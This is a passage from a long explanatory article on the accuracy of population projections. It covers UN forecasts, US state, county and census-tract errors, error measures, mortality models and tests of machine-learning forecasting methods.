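The change does not prove that the original 30% was wrong, since a probability should change when new data arrive. But a change this large should be fairly rare. If the UN's probabilities are accurate, a peak follows 80% of the time when a forecast rises from 30% to 80%. Since the overall chance of a peak is only 30%, the chance of such a rise can be at most 0.30 / 0.80, or three in eight. One such revision could easily be bad luck, but a second in the same direction would suggest that the model consistently projects too much fertility.

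In August 2026, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania and a co-author published a projection in which world population peaks at 9.0 billion in 2056, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). The peak is about thirty years earlier and 1.3 billion lower than in the UN's main series. They found that fertility was in long-term decline in 219 countries and areas, with no clear sign of lasting stabilization in any of them.

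### The dispute over recovery in very-low-fertility countries

Much of the disagreement concerns μ, the level to which fertility drifts after its decline. Before 2010, the UN assumed that every country would end up at 1.85 children per woman. In the first version of the Bayesian model, Raftery's group set μ at 2.1 for every country because that is roughly replacement level. Using data from 21 countries with rising fertility, they estimated that 89% of the gap between a country's fertility and μ remained after each five-year period.

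The choice of μ matters little at first but a great deal later. The table shows the expected fertility rate for a country that starts at 1.3 children per woman, if 89% of the gap between its rate and μ remains after each five-year period.

| Long-run level μ | After 5 years | After 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1.39 | 1.96 |
| 1.62 | 1.34 | 1.56 |
| 1.5 | 1.32 | 1.47 |

The demographers Basten, Coleman and Gu objected in 2012 that the UN's assumption of 2.1 children per woman did not suit South Korea, Japan, Hong Kong, Singapore or Taiwan. Their own statistical agencies projected lower fertility than the UN did. Experts in a survey also expected a smaller recovery, and surveys of families showed no immediate wish for more children. The demographers argued that the UN had relied mostly on Europe's experience and had no reason to expect East Asia to follow it.

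Raftery and colleagues replied that they did not necessarily accept the criticism, but they changed the model so that each country could have its own μ. The results supported the critics in Singapore, the only one of the five places where their claim could be tested, because only its fertility had risen enough to enter the third phase. Singapore's long-run level fell from 2.1 to 1.5. The projections for the other 20 countries barely changed. The UN adopted the revised model in its 2012 edition.

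The average long-run fertility level has kept falling. Raftery recalled in the interview that the first estimate from the revised model was 1.85, the same figure UN demographers had used before the statisticians arrived. In the 2024 edition, the average for the 39 countries and areas in the third phase is 1.62 in 2100. The 95% interval is 1.33 to 1.85, so the old assumption is now at its upper limit.

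The UN defends its projection of a long-term rise in fertility by pointing to increases in many European and East Asian countries, but accepts that such a rise is not universal. Where fertility has long been low with no sign of recovery, it projects that fertility will stay low in the near future.

The way the UN selects the countries weakens this defense. A country enters the third phase only after its fertility has risen twice in a row, so the data on long-run fertility exclude countries where fertility fell and stayed down. But a country stays in the group if its fertility falls again, which makes the selection less one-sided. Japan, for example, is in the group because its fertility rose between 2005 and 2015, but it has since dropped to a record low. Such reversals probably help explain why the average has fallen.

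South Korea is not in the group, and Singapore no longer is. Because South Korea has had no recovery of its own, the model estimates its long-run fertility level from other countries' data. The 2,000 simulated paths differ in when fertility stops falling and how far it recovers, but all of them follow the three-phase pattern and eventually enter the third phase. If that pattern is wrong and fertility in very-low-fertility countries keeps declining, the lower bounds of the intervals will have been too high.

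### Probabilities from national agencies

The statistical agencies of the Netherlands and New Zealand publish official probabilistic projections, while those of the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea still mainly publish variants. Methods for making probabilistic projections have been available since at least the 2000s, when a project led by Nico Keilman and Juha Alho used the errors of past forecasts to make them for all European countries. Raftery said in the interview that Europe's statistical agencies had not really adopted the project's approach.

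Outside researchers can add probabilities to an agency's variants. *Stochastic population forecasts based on conditional expert opinions* does this for Italy by treating the official scenarios for 2030 and 2050 as expert opinions and simulating populations around them. The scenarios do not show how closely men's and women's life expectancies move together, so the main example assumes that the two vary independently. In reality they are closely related, and if women live longer than projected, men probably will too. Assuming independence therefore understates how far the number of old people could be from the projection.

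In *A new approach to probabilistic population forecasting with an application to Estonia*, Swanson and Tayman (2025) propose a simpler method than the UN's, which they consider hard to explain and too demanding of data and staff time for many agencies. Their method takes an existing cohort-component projection and adds an interval from a statistical model of past population density. Because land area is constant, the model in effect measures how irregularly the total population has grown.

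For Estonia, Swanson and Tayman used population data from 1950 to 2020 and a Census Bureau projection of 971,000 people in 2050. The density model gave a 95% interval for 2050 of 42% either side of its central forecast. Applying that percentage to the Census Bureau's figure gives an interval from 559,000 to 1.38 million. For 2030, the interval is only about 8% either side. They also give 66% intervals, because they think 95% intervals may be too wide to be useful.

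When applied to the world population, the Estonian method gave intervals similar to the UN's but somewhat wider. Only a comparison with later populations can show which method is better calibrated, so the difference does not show that the UN's intervals are too narrow. The Estonian method gives no intervals for age groups, births, deaths or migration, so a pension ministry that needs the likely range for the number of people over 65 would still have to use something closer to the UN's approach.

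### The delayed next edition

The 2024 edition was still the latest listed on the UN Population Division's website in November 2026. The next was due in July 2026, but the UN has postponed it to 2027, partly because of cuts in foreign aid, according to *World Population Day 2026 offers little cheer* (2026), an article by The Overpopulation Project, an advocacy group.

The group also expects aid cuts to make household surveys less frequent. In many poor countries that do not register all births and deaths, these surveys are the most reliable source on fertility and mortality. The UN's intervals can account for the added uncertainty about past fertility, but not yet about past mortality.

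## States, counties and neighbourhoods: why error grows as areas get smaller

When a family moves from Ohio to Florida, the populations of both states change but the population of the United States does not. Projections below the national level therefore need two more terms in the balancing equation, one for people who arrive from the rest of the country and one for people who leave for it. This domestic migration is often the main reason a state or county grows or shrinks, and it changes faster than birth and death rates do.

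Unexpected changes are also less likely to cancel out in a small area. If a builder puts up 200 houses and 500 people move in, a county of 10,000 grows by 5%, but a state of 1 million grows by only 0.05%. Small areas have less data too. A birth rate calculated from a dozen births is unreliable, and areas smaller than a county seldom have usable figures on who moves in and out.

Agencies usually adjust local projections so that they add up to the national one. If an agency's state projections add up to 98 million and its national projection is 100 million, it raises every state's projection by about 2%. This adjustment passes any error in the national total down to the states.

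### The state projections for 2000

In 1996 the Census Bureau published projections for the 50 states and the District of Columbia, starting from its estimates for 1994 and 1995. People can move from each of these 51 areas to any of the other 50, which makes 2,550 possible flows. The Bureau measured each flow over 19 years by matching people's tax returns from one year to the next. It then published two series that differed only in how they projected the flows. Series A, which the Bureau preferred, extended past trends with a statistical model. Series B linked migration to projected changes in employment.

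Campbell (2002), in *Evaluating Forecast Error in State Population Projections Using Census 2000 Counts*, compared both series with the 2000 census and with a much simpler projection, which extended each state's growth between the 1990 census and the Bureau's mid-1995 estimate in a straight line.

| | Series A | Series B | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE, all 51 areas | 2.63% | 2.44% | 2.54% |
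| Areas projected too low | 41 | 42 | 40 |
| District of Columbia | −8.4% | −7.3% | −11.4% |
| Nevada | −7.1% | −7.5% | −8.6% |
| Arizona | −7.0% | −6.3% | −8.0% |
| Wyoming | +5.8% | +4.7% | +2.1% |

On average, the Bureau's detailed projections were only slightly more accurate than a straight-line projection. They were better for the District of Columbia, Nevada and Arizona, which had the largest errors, and they also gave age, sex and race, which a straight line cannot.

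In *Population Forecast Errors*, Rayer (2008) found much the same for counties in ten states. After about five years, the states' own cohort-component projections were off by 3.5% on average and simple extrapolations by 3.4%. One reason he gives is that birth, death and migration rates can be as hard to project as the total population. Any machine-learning method for small areas should therefore have to beat both a simple extrapolation and the official projection.

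### Errors in domestic migration

Wang's *Evaluation of Census Bureau's 1995-2025 State Population Projections* measured the errors in each component of the same projections. In Series A, the average error was 6% for births, 7% for deaths, 32% for net international migration and 193% for net domestic migration.

The 193% figure exaggerates the problem, because percentage errors become very large when net migration is close to zero. The Bureau projected that Utah would gain 112,548 people from other states in five years. It later estimated that Utah had lost 5,247, so the projection was off by more than 2,200%. Utah alone accounts for 44 of the 193 percentage points. The migration error was about 118,000 people, or 5% of Utah's population. Utah's projected total population was still 1.7% too low, because other errors more than offset the overestimate of migration.

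Wang found no correlation between a state's percentage error in domestic migration and the error in its total population, and concluded that the Bureau did not need a complicated migration model. The straight-line result supports that conclusion better than the lack of correlation does, because a percentage error in net migration depends heavily on how close the true figure was to zero. Dividing the error in the number of migrants by each state's population would have been a better test.

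### What the national total did to the states

The state projections in Series A and Series B both had to add up to the Bureau's national projection, which was 7.4 million below the 2000 count. They were therefore too low in total, whatever the Bureau assumed about migration between states.

A correct national total would not have helped much. Raising every figure in Series A by 2.7%, so that the total matches the census, lowers the average state error only from 2.63% to about 2.5%. The change would bring the projections for California, New York and Texas closer to the count, but move those for Wyoming, Montana and Alaska further away, because they were already too high. The low national total explains why most state projections were too low, but the error that remains after the correction comes from how the Bureau divided the population among the states.

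The MAPE also gives every state equal weight, so Wyoming's excess of 29,000 people raises it more than California's shortfall of 1.4 million. A federal agency that distributes money according to population might care more about California's error.

### State projections for 2020

The Census Bureau released its last state projections in 2005, and the Cooper Center later began producing its own. The Center's projections for 2020 missed the census counts by an average of 1.1%. Among the states, errors ranged from 0.06% in Kansas to 3.4% in Idaho. The error for the District of Columbia was 6.2%.

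The Cooper Center contrasts its average with errors of 3% to 5% in the Bureau's earlier projections. That comparison is too generous to the Center, which started from 2017 estimates and projected less than three years ahead. Campbell cites errors of 1.1% after two years and 1.6% after three for a Bureau series from 1987, and suggests users should expect errors of about 0.5% a year in short-term projections. By that standard, the Center did slightly better than usual.

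The Center projected too many people for most southern and western states, which had been growing fast, and too few for New England and the Midwest. Rayer found the same tendency among counties over most of the twentieth century. Extrapolations were usually too high for places that had grown quickly and too low for places that had shrunk, because extreme growth rates tend to move back towards the average.

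### Typical errors by size and horizon

Rayer, Smith and Tayman (2009), in *Empirical Prediction Intervals for County Population Forecasts*, tested extrapolations for 2,482 American counties whose boundaries had stayed roughly the same since 1900. For every census between 1920 and 1990, they projected each county's population forward with seven simple methods, dropped the highest and lowest results and averaged the other five.

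The next table compares their results with those for larger and smaller areas. The longer-range figures for states come from *An Evaluation of Population Projections by Age*, in which Smith and Tayman tested official projections made after the censuses of 1970, 1980 and 1990. They also cite an earlier test on census tracts in Florida. Census tracts are neighbourhoods that average about 4,000 people.

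| MAPE, total population | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Mulder) | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.8% | – |
| States (Campbell; Smith and Tayman) | 2.4–2.6% | 3.4–6.9% | 6.0–11.2% | 9.4% |
| Counties (Rayer; Rayer and colleagues) | 3.4–3.5% | 10.2% | 18.9% | 29.5% |
| Florida census tracts (Smith and Tayman) | – | 18% | – | – |

The rows cover different periods and methods, so their errors can be compared only roughly. The county figures for ten years or more include the Depression and the Second World War. For 2000, the average county error after ten years was only 6.2%. Rayer and colleagues attribute this lower error mostly to larger populations and steadier growth.

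Errors in the smallest places can be larger than the average, so the next table gives the error that 90% of counties stayed within.

| County population at the start | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5,000 | 38.5% | 64.0% | 93.1% |
| 5,000–15,000 | 23.9% | 45.6% | 71.3% |
| 15,000–50,000 | 19.3% | 35.7% | 55.2% |
| Over 50,000 | 19.2% | 34.0% | 50.3% |

Accuracy improves most between very small and fairly small counties, and above 15,000 people size makes little difference. Past growth affects accuracy at every size. After 20 years, nine in ten projections were within 32% for counties whose population had changed by less than 10% a decade, and within 63% for those that had grown by more than 25% a decade. Rayer concludes that growth is a better guide to accuracy than size, except in the smallest places.

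Rayer and colleagues also tested whether past errors can serve as a prediction interval. They took the size of error that 90% of counties had stayed within in one period and checked how many stayed within it in the next. On average 91% did, though the share ranged from 80% to more than 98% in single periods. The direction of the errors was much less stable. The ten-year projections averaged 9.5% too low for 1980 and 4.0% too high for 1990. A county planner can therefore use past errors to estimate the likely size of an error, but not its direction.

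### Which age groups are worst

Smith and Tayman compared projections by age for the United States, its states and Florida's counties. The table shows the average size of the projections' errors about ten years ahead, across five national, three state and two county series.

| Age | United States | States | Florida counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 15.7% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| 5–14 | 1.4% | 5.7% | 8.6% |
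| 15–24 | 2.7% | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| 25–34 | 2.0% | 8.0% | 13.0% |
| 35–44 | 0.8% | 5.2% | 11.0% |
| 45–54 | 1.4% | 4.4% | 10.4% |
| 55–64 | 1.1% | 4.1% | 11.3% |
| 65 and over | 2.9% | 3.5% | 10.6% |
| Total population | 1.6% | 4.8% | 7.1% |

Nationally, only the youngest group has a large error, because none of these children had been born when the projections began. The Bureau's projection of under-fives was 36% too high for 1970, after the baby boom ended, but only 1.4% too low for 2000.

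State projections have their second-largest errors for people aged 25 to 34, because young adults move more than anyone else. Their moves also change the number of potential mothers in each state, which makes the number of small children harder to project.

Migration accounted for almost 90% of Florida's population growth in the decades before the study, and many of the migrants were retired. This is why the county errors are large at every age, including over 65. Florida is unusual, so its counties are a poor guide to errors at older ages elsewhere.

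Differences in error between age groups shrink as the projection horizon gets longer, because errors in a cohort's size stay with it as it ages. In the oldest state series, the largest error for any age group was three times the smallest after about ten years and 1.4 times the smallest after about 30.

### The Hamilton-Perry method

A full cohort-component projection needs birth, death and migration rates by age, which few neighbourhoods have. In 1962 Hamilton and Perry proposed a shortcut that needs only two censuses. It divides the size of a cohort at the second census by its size at the first, then assumes that the next cohort will change in the same proportion.

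*The Accuracy of Hamilton–Perry Population Projections for Census Tracts* (Baker, Swanson and Tayman, 2021) illustrates the Hamilton–Perry method with national census counts. There were 18.35 million children aged 0–4 in 1990 and 20.53 million aged 10–14 in 2000, a ratio of 20.53 ÷ 18.35, or about 1.118. In 2000 there were 19.18 million children aged 0–4, so the method projects 19.18 × 1.118 = 21.4 million aged 10–14 in 2010. The 2010 census counted 20.7 million, so the projection was 3.7% too high.

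The ratio combines the effects of deaths and migration. It is above 1 here because far more children immigrated than died. Changes in how well the census counts people also affect the ratio. The 1990 census missed more people than the 2000 census did, so some of the apparent growth in this cohort may be due to better counting.

Children under ten at the projected date were not alive at the last census and have no ratio of their own, so the method projects them from the number of adults. In 2000 there were 0.326 children under five for each person aged 20 to 34, and the method assumes this ratio will be the same in 2010.

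Smith and Tayman compared this shortcut with full cohort-component projections, after adjusting its results to match separate projections of each area's total population. Its ten-year errors for states, averaged over the age groups, were 7.0% for 1990 and 5.6% for 2000, compared with 7.7% and 4.9% for the Bureau's projections. For Florida counties after 20 years, the errors were 15.4% for the shortcut and 15.2% for the full method. An agency that lacks local birth, death and migration rates therefore loses little accuracy by using the shortcut, at least for projections of up to 20 years.

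### The test on 65,221 census tracts

Baker and colleagues ran the first nationwide test of the method on neighborhoods. They calculated ratios for each tract from the 1990 and 2000 censuses, used them to project its 2010 population by age and sex, and compared the result with the 2010 count. They left out 8,386 of the 73,607 tracts because at least one age group was empty in one of the censuses. Those tracts were probably among the smallest and most unusual, so the test may understate the method's errors.

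Without any adjustment, the projected number of men in a tract was off by 20.8% on average and the number of women by 19.1%. Both projections were usually too high. Fewer than 1% of the tracts accounted for much of these average errors.

Suppose a tract grew from 2,000 people to 6,000 in the 1990s as builders filled it with houses. The method projects that the population will roughly triple again, to 18,000. If there is no land left and the population stays at 6,000, that projection is 200% too high. A straight-line projection gives 10,000, which is 67% too high.

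For this reason, Baker and colleagues also made a controlled version. They extended each tract's total population in a straight line and scaled its age groups to match. Unlike the Bureau's control, this one gives each tract its own total, and the tracts don't have to add up to the national projection. The method projected negative populations for 42 tracts, which they reset to zero.

### How a few extreme areas inflate the average

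A projection can be several hundred percent too high but at most 100% too low. A few very high projections can therefore pull the MAPE well above the error in most places. If nine tracts have errors of 4% and a tenth has an error of 64%, the MAPE is 10%, which is 2.5 times the error in nine of the ten tracts.

The median, which is the middle error when they are put in order, is 4% here. It gives a good idea of the typical tract, but it would still be 4% if the tenth tract were off by 500%. Demographers developed the rescaled MAPE, or MAPE-R, as a compromise that uses every error but gives extreme ones less influence:

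**MAPE-R = [(e₁^λ + e₂^λ + … + eₙ^λ) ÷ n]^(1/λ)**

Each e is one area's percentage error without its sign, and n is the number of areas. The analyst chooses the power λ that makes the transformed errors as symmetrical as possible. If λ is 0.5 in the example, each error is replaced by its square root, so the nine small errors become 2 each and the large one becomes 8. The average of the ten values is 2.6, and squaring it gives a MAPE-R of 6.8%, between the median and the MAPE.

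*MAPE-R* (Swanson, Tayman and Bryan, 2011) tested the measure on ten-year forecasts for American counties and found that it described the average error better than the MAPE when some errors were extreme. Using the measure makes a large difference to the tract results, which are given here for men.

| Age | MAPE, no control | MAPE, controlled | MAPE-R, no control | MAPE-R, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
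| 0–4 | 37.9% | 30.5% | 19.8% | 20.6% |
| 25–29 | 42.4% | 32.4% | 21.7% | 21.8% |
| 50–54 | 21.9% | 18.1% | 11.9% | 12.4% |
| 85 and over | 50.7% | 42.7% | 26.9% | 27.8% |
| All men | 20.8% | 15.9% | 8.4% | 10.3% |

The control lowers the MAPE in every row but slightly raises the MAPE-R. It seems to have reduced the errors in the few tracts with absurd projections without improving the projection for a typical tract. Baker and colleagues conclude from the MAPE that a straight line projects a tract's total better than the Hamilton-Perry method does, but the Hamilton-Perry method has the lower MAPE-R for men. Their figures for the total number of women after control are inconsistent, so those figures can't show which method is better.

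Baker and colleagues also call the uncontrolled projections surprisingly accurate and say their errors are in the range of earlier state and county tests. That seems too generous, because the ordinary MAPE for men ranged from 21% to 51% depending on age, compared with 6% to 16% in the county tests they cite.

The choice of measure also changes the ranking of the state projections for 2000. Series B was slightly more accurate than the straight-line projection by the MAPE but slightly less accurate by the MAPE-R (2.06% against 2.00%). The straight-line projection was a little closer for the typical state but much further off for the District of Columbia.

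The MAPE-R suits readers who want the likely error in an ordinary neighbourhood. Planners for a school district on the edge of a booming city would learn more from the error that 90% of areas stayed within, because their district is more likely to be an extreme case. Rayer, however, considers the ordinary MAPE good enough for practical purposes.

### Errors that were already in the estimates

Part of the error in local projections comes from not knowing how many people live in a place now. The Bureau's state estimates for 2000 used records of births, deaths and moves up to that year, but Wang found that they missed the census by 2.6% on average. Projections made five years earlier, without the records for those five years, had the same average error.

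The main reason was that the 1990 census missed 1.6% of the population, compared with 0.06% in 2000. When Wang corrected each state for the people missed in 1990, the average error fell from 2.6% to 2.2% for Series A and from 2.6% to 1.5% for the estimates. In the West, the correction made the projections worse because many were already too high.

Wang also found that states with poor estimates tended to have poor projections, and that errors in the estimates explained more of the projection error than any single component did. But those estimates were for 2000, so they include both errors in the starting population and mistakes about migration after 1995, which the comparison cannot separate.

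A projection also looks more accurate when evaluators compare it with estimates instead of a census, because the projection and the estimates share the same mistakes. The error in Series A is 2.6% against the census but between 1.5% and 1.7% against estimates. Evaluators had only estimates to compare with the Bureau's 1992 series, so its error of 1.6% after five years would probably have been larger against a census.

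England's 2021 census showed the same problem. The Office for National Statistics checked four series of local projections, with base years from 2012 to 2018, against 2021 population estimates that used the census. The average error was smallest for regions, larger for counties and largest for local authorities, the areas run by a single council. All four series projected too many people for London, which had the largest error of any region. The average error for London boroughs reached 7.5% in the 2014-based series, while other types of local authority averaged between 2% and 3%.

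London's population is hard to project because so many people move in and out, both internationally and within the country. Size alone does not explain the errors, since Camden and Westminster, two central boroughs, had large errors for their size, while Birmingham and Leeds had small ones. The date of the comparison may also have made London look worse, because the pandemic made immigration unusually low in early 2021.

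After the census, the ONS revised its population estimates for every local authority. In most of the places with the largest projection errors, the revision was similar in size and direction to the error. If the ONS had compared the projections with its old estimates for 2021, the errors in those places would have been much smaller.

The estimates and the projections probably both relied on poor migration data in the decade after the 2011 census. A wrong starting number is a less likely explanation, at least for the 2012-based series, which began only a year after that census. In most of the places with the largest errors, migration accounted for most of the gap, but in Camden, Sheffield and West Northamptonshire the largest part was a change in population that the ONS could not attribute to births, deaths or migration.

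## Statistical and machine-learning methods: what tests against standard projections show

Researchers have tried to improve on official projections by fitting models to past data and relying less on expert judgement. Some of these models replace only the death rates in the cohort-component method. Others extrapolate a town's total population directly, without modelling births, deaths or migration.

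The best evidence for a statistical or machine-learning model is a held-out test, in which researchers fit the model to data up to some past year, forecast the years that followed and compare the forecast with what happened. The model must not use data from the later years, and researchers should compare it with a method that is hard to beat, such as the constant-growth benchmark that did better than many Census Bureau projections. Some recent studies that report large gains violate one of these conditions.

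### The Lee-Carter model

The best-known of these models forecasts death rates. Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter published it in 1992:

**log m(x,t) = a(x) + b(x) × k(t)**

Here m(x,t) is the death rate at age x in year t. The term a(x) is the logarithm of the death rate at age x, averaged over all years of data. It reflects the usual age pattern, with mortality high in infancy, low in childhood and rising steadily after that. The term k(t) is a single number for the overall level of mortality in year t, and it falls as people live longer. The term b(x) measures how much the death rate at age x changes when k changes.

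Many combinations of a, b and k give the same death rates. To settle on one, statisticians make the b values add up to 1 and the k values add up to 0, as Wong and Valdez (2026) do in *Bayesian mortality forecasting with a Conway–Maxwell–Poisson specification*.

If k falls by 1.5 a year, it will be 30 lower after 20 years. If b is 0.010 at age 70, the logarithm of the death rate at that age falls by 0.30, so the rate falls by 26%. If b is 0.020 at age 5, the rate at that age falls by 45%.

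Only k has to be forecast, because a and b stay fixed. The usual method is a random walk with drift:

**k(t+1) = k(t) + d + e(t)**

The drift d is the average yearly change in the past, and e(t) is a random term that averages zero. If k fell from 30 to −30 over 40 years, d is −1.5. The random terms accumulate, so the uncertainty grows with the square root of the number of years ahead. If the random terms typically have a size of 2, the forecast of k is uncertain by about 2 after one year and by about 10 after 25. This extrapolation works because k has almost always followed a straight line, as Basellini, Camarda and Booth (2023) note in *Thirty years on*, a review of the method.

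Girosi and King (2007) prove in *Understanding the Lee-Carter Mortality Forecasting Method* that, because the b values are fixed, the forecast death rates eventually form an unrealistic pattern by age. For example, suppose the death rate is now 10% higher at 71 than at 70, and b is 0.012 at 71 and 0.010 at 70. After a century in which k falls by 150, the forecast death rate would be 19% lower at 71 than at 70. Girosi and King also show that Lee-Carter is a special case of a simpler model, in which the death rate at each age follows its own random walk with drift, and that the simpler model is less often biased.

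Demographers have applied the same idea to other components. *Multiregional Population Forecasting* uses Lee-Carter-type models to forecast births, deaths and migration for the Australian states and territories. It found that fairly small regional differences in the ages of international migrants greatly affected the results.

### Tests of newer mortality models

Clark (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Mortality*, tested a new model against Lee-Carter on death rates from about 50 populations. The model reduces the rates to five patterns that both sexes and all countries share, then forecasts how strongly each country follows each pattern. Each country's trend gradually moves towards a weighted average of the mean trend across all countries (80%) and its own trend (20%). The forecasts start every ten years from 1960 to 2010 and run for up to 15 years.

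The table compares errors in life expectancy at birth, in years. Hyndman-Ullah extends Lee-Carter by using six age patterns instead of one.

| | Average size of error | Bias | Error in the gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee-Carter | 1.74 | −1.18 | 1.11 |
| Hyndman-Ullah | 1.44 | −0.66 | 0.84 |
| Clark's model | 1.44 | +0.35 | 0.60 |

The new model's average error was 17% smaller than Lee-Carter's, but no smaller than that of Hyndman-Ullah, which dates from 2007. The comparison also slightly favors the new model, because Clark ran Lee-Carter without its original step of adjusting k to match the recorded number of deaths. Clark also tried 231 ways of weighting the target trend and seems to have picked the best by its results in these same tests. The new model's clearest gain is in forecasting the gap between the sexes, because it treats men and women together.

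All three methods had an easier task than an agency does, because Clark left out years with wars or pandemics.

Even a real gain of 0.3 years would change a population total very little. In a country with a million births a year, no migration and a life expectancy of 80, the population settles at 80 million. If people lived 0.3 years longer, it would settle at 80.3 million, or 0.4% more. The number of pensioners would rise more, by roughly 2%, because most of the extra people would be old.

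Clark's 95% prediction intervals contained only 86.9% of the actual results. Widening them by 57% raised this to 93.7%, but Clark calculated that adjustment from the errors in the same tests, so it is not evidence that the intervals will work on new data. The same adjustment made the 80% intervals too wide, raising the share of results they contained from 75.7% to 87.3%.

Wong and Valdez studied why intervals for deaths are often too narrow. Many models assume that the number of deaths follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average. If such a model forecasts 400 deaths at some age, 95% of outcomes would fall within about 39 of that number. Real deaths vary more because people of the same age differ in health, income and smoking. They used the Conway-Maxwell-Poisson distribution, which has an extra parameter for this variation. With the basic Lee-Carter model, they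 estimated a variance 4.2 times the average, which would widen the range from 39 to about 80 deaths on either side of the forecast.

They fitted the models to deaths of men in England and Wales from 1961 to 2002 and used them to forecast deaths from 2003 to 2021. The table gives the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far a forecast's whole range of outcomes is from the actual number of deaths. Lower scores are better. The negative binomial is another distribution that allows extra variation.

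| | Poisson | Negative binomial | Conway-Maxwell-Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee-Carter | 235.6 | 255.0 | 227.6 |
| Lee-Carter with year of birth | 154.0 | 153.3 | 151.9 |

By this measure, the new distribution improved on the Poisson by only 3% in the basic model and 1% in the model with year of birth. Adding year of birth improved the score by about a third with every distribution except the negative binomial, where the gain was 40%. The ONS already allows for year of birth in its mortality projections.

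The new distribution did much better on the logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes forecasts that give almost no chance to something that then happens. But adding year of birth made that score worse for every distribution, so the more accurate forecasts may also have been overconfident. Wong and Valdez say that their intervals had high coverage and the Poisson intervals had low coverage, but they give no percentages. They also used the actual number of men at each age after 2002, which a forecaster in 2002 would have had to project.

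Neural networks have been used less in this work. Clark uses one to estimate a country's death rates at every age from its child mortality, which could help where few deaths are registered, but makes the forecasts with conventional time-series methods. *Clustering country-level all-cause mortality data* (2025), a review, describes a neural network that keeps the forecasts for similar countries from diverging indefinitely. Li and Lee had extended the Lee-Carter method in 2005 to do this for a group of populations. This makes the forecasts more plausible, but only a test on held-out data can show whether it makes them more accurate.

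### Small areas in Australia and New Zealand

Machine learning generally needs a lot of data, which a country's thousands of small areas can provide. In *Evaluation of the best M4 competition methods for small area population forecasting*, Wilson, Grossman and Temple tested the ten best methods from M4, a contest in which researchers forecast time series from many fields. They used the methods to forecast the total populations of 2,067 areas in Australia and 2,054 in New Zealand. The typical Australian area had about 9,700 people and the typical New Zealand one about 2,300.

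The contest's winning method combines exponential smoothing, which gives recent years more weight, with a recurrent neural network, which processes a series in order and carries information forward. Researchers train the network on all the areas in a country together. The runner-up averages nine forecasts and sets their weights by gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

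Wilson and colleagues compared these methods with two simple benchmarks. One extends the past decade's growth in a straight line, or at a constant percentage rate if the area is shrinking. The other, the share method, averages two forecasts. In one, each area keeps its share of the national population, and in the other, it receives a share of national growth based on its recent trend.

The table gives the median percentage error, ignoring signs, after Wilson and colleagues scaled each set of forecasts to match the official national projection.

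| | Straight line | Share method | Neural-network hybrid | Boosted combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 5 years from 2006 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Australia, 5 years from 2011 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Australia, 10 years from 2006 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| New Zealand, 5 years from 2010 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| New Zealand, 5 years from 2015 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| New Zealand, 10 years from 2010 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 7.7 |

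The neural-network hybrid was more accurate than both benchmarks in three of the six comparisons, and the boosted combination was in two. The largest improvement was 0.4 percentage points, or 40 people in an area of 10,000. In the ten-year forecasts for New Zealand, both methods were less accurate than the share method by at least one percentage point.

Even these results may slightly overstate the new methods' accuracy. The neural network's first ten-year forecasts were poor because the series were so short, so Wilson and colleagues instead forecast five years, added the result to the data and forecast another five. They also replaced two forecasts for Prestons, a fast-growing area in New Zealand, with the straight-line forecast, as any planner would have done. The boosted combination had forecast more than 1 million people there, and another of the ten methods had forecast more than 43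 million, over eight times the country's population.

None of the methods eliminated very large errors. Depending on the method and the period, 10% to 20% of areas had errors above 10% after five years or above 20% after ten years.

The method with the lowest overall error in Australia, by a tiny margin, sorts series into groups with similar trends and takes a weighted average of standard statistical forecasts for each group. It uses no neural network or boosting. Earlier research also found that averaging several forecasts often reduced the error. For example, if two methods forecast 10,600 and 9,500 people for a town that turns out to have 10,000, their average of 10,050 is much closer than either forecast. Averaging helps less when all the methods miss in the same direction.

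Another Australian paper, *Can machine learning improve small area population forecasts?* (Grossman, Bandara and colleagues, 2022), proposed averaging forecasts from established demographic methods, exponential smoothing and machine learning. *Development and evaluation of probabilistic forecasting methods for small area populations* (Grossman, Bandara and colleagues, 2024) evaluated methods that also estimate how uncertain a forecast is, and noted that researchers had done little such work for small areas.

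These tests cover only total populations, so they cannot show whether machine learning would forecast the number of schoolchildren or pensioners better than a cohort-component projection. Kim and Kim's *Small-Area Population Forecasting of Shrinking Cities in South Korea* compares the two approaches for South Korean districts, but its projections run from 2020 to 2040, so most of the outcomes are still unknown.

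### A pretrained model for American states

In *Comparative Analysis of Time Series Foundation Models for Demographic Forecasting*, Akella and Farah (2025) report much larger gains. They used TimesFM, a neural network that its developers had trained on about 100 billion data points from many fields so that it could extend series outside its training data. Akella and Farah trained it further on the populations of racial groups in American states from 1990 to 2016, and tested it on 2017 to 2022. TimesFM had the lowest error in 13 of the 15 cases they tabulate, and a straight line had the lowest error in the other two.

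The test seems to have been unfair, judging by the figures for American Indians in California. ARIMA, a standard time-series model, forecast 717,909 people for 2021. The recorded figure was 360,607, and TimesFM's forecast was within 0.02% of it. A group of that size does not halve in a few years, so the drop almost certainly reflects a change in who counted as American Indian in the data. Akella and Farah took their figures up to 2019 from one source and those from 2020 onward from another. A model given data only up to 2016 could not have predicted this change, so TimesFM probably received some of the later figures as input, while ARIMA and the straight line did not.

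Some of the data also look wrong. Wyoming has only a few thousand Asian residents, yet the straight-line forecast of their number was off by about 80,000. Akella and Farah did not compare TimesFM with a cohort-component projection or with constant growth, so the study does not show whether pretrained models improve on standard methods.

### A neural network inside the cohort-component method

In *Human population dynamics as a Bayesian inverse transport problem*, Qi (2026) keeps the aging step of the cohort-component method, so that only the survivors of each age group move up to the next age. Without this step, a model that extends only past totals can produce impossible results, such as more 50-year-olds than there were 49-year-olds a year earlier in a country with no immigration. One small neural network supplies the survival shares, and another supplies the total fertility rate and the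 ages at which women have children. Qi fits both to population data for China, Japan and South Korea and draws 4,000 plausible versions of the networks, each of which gives a different projection.

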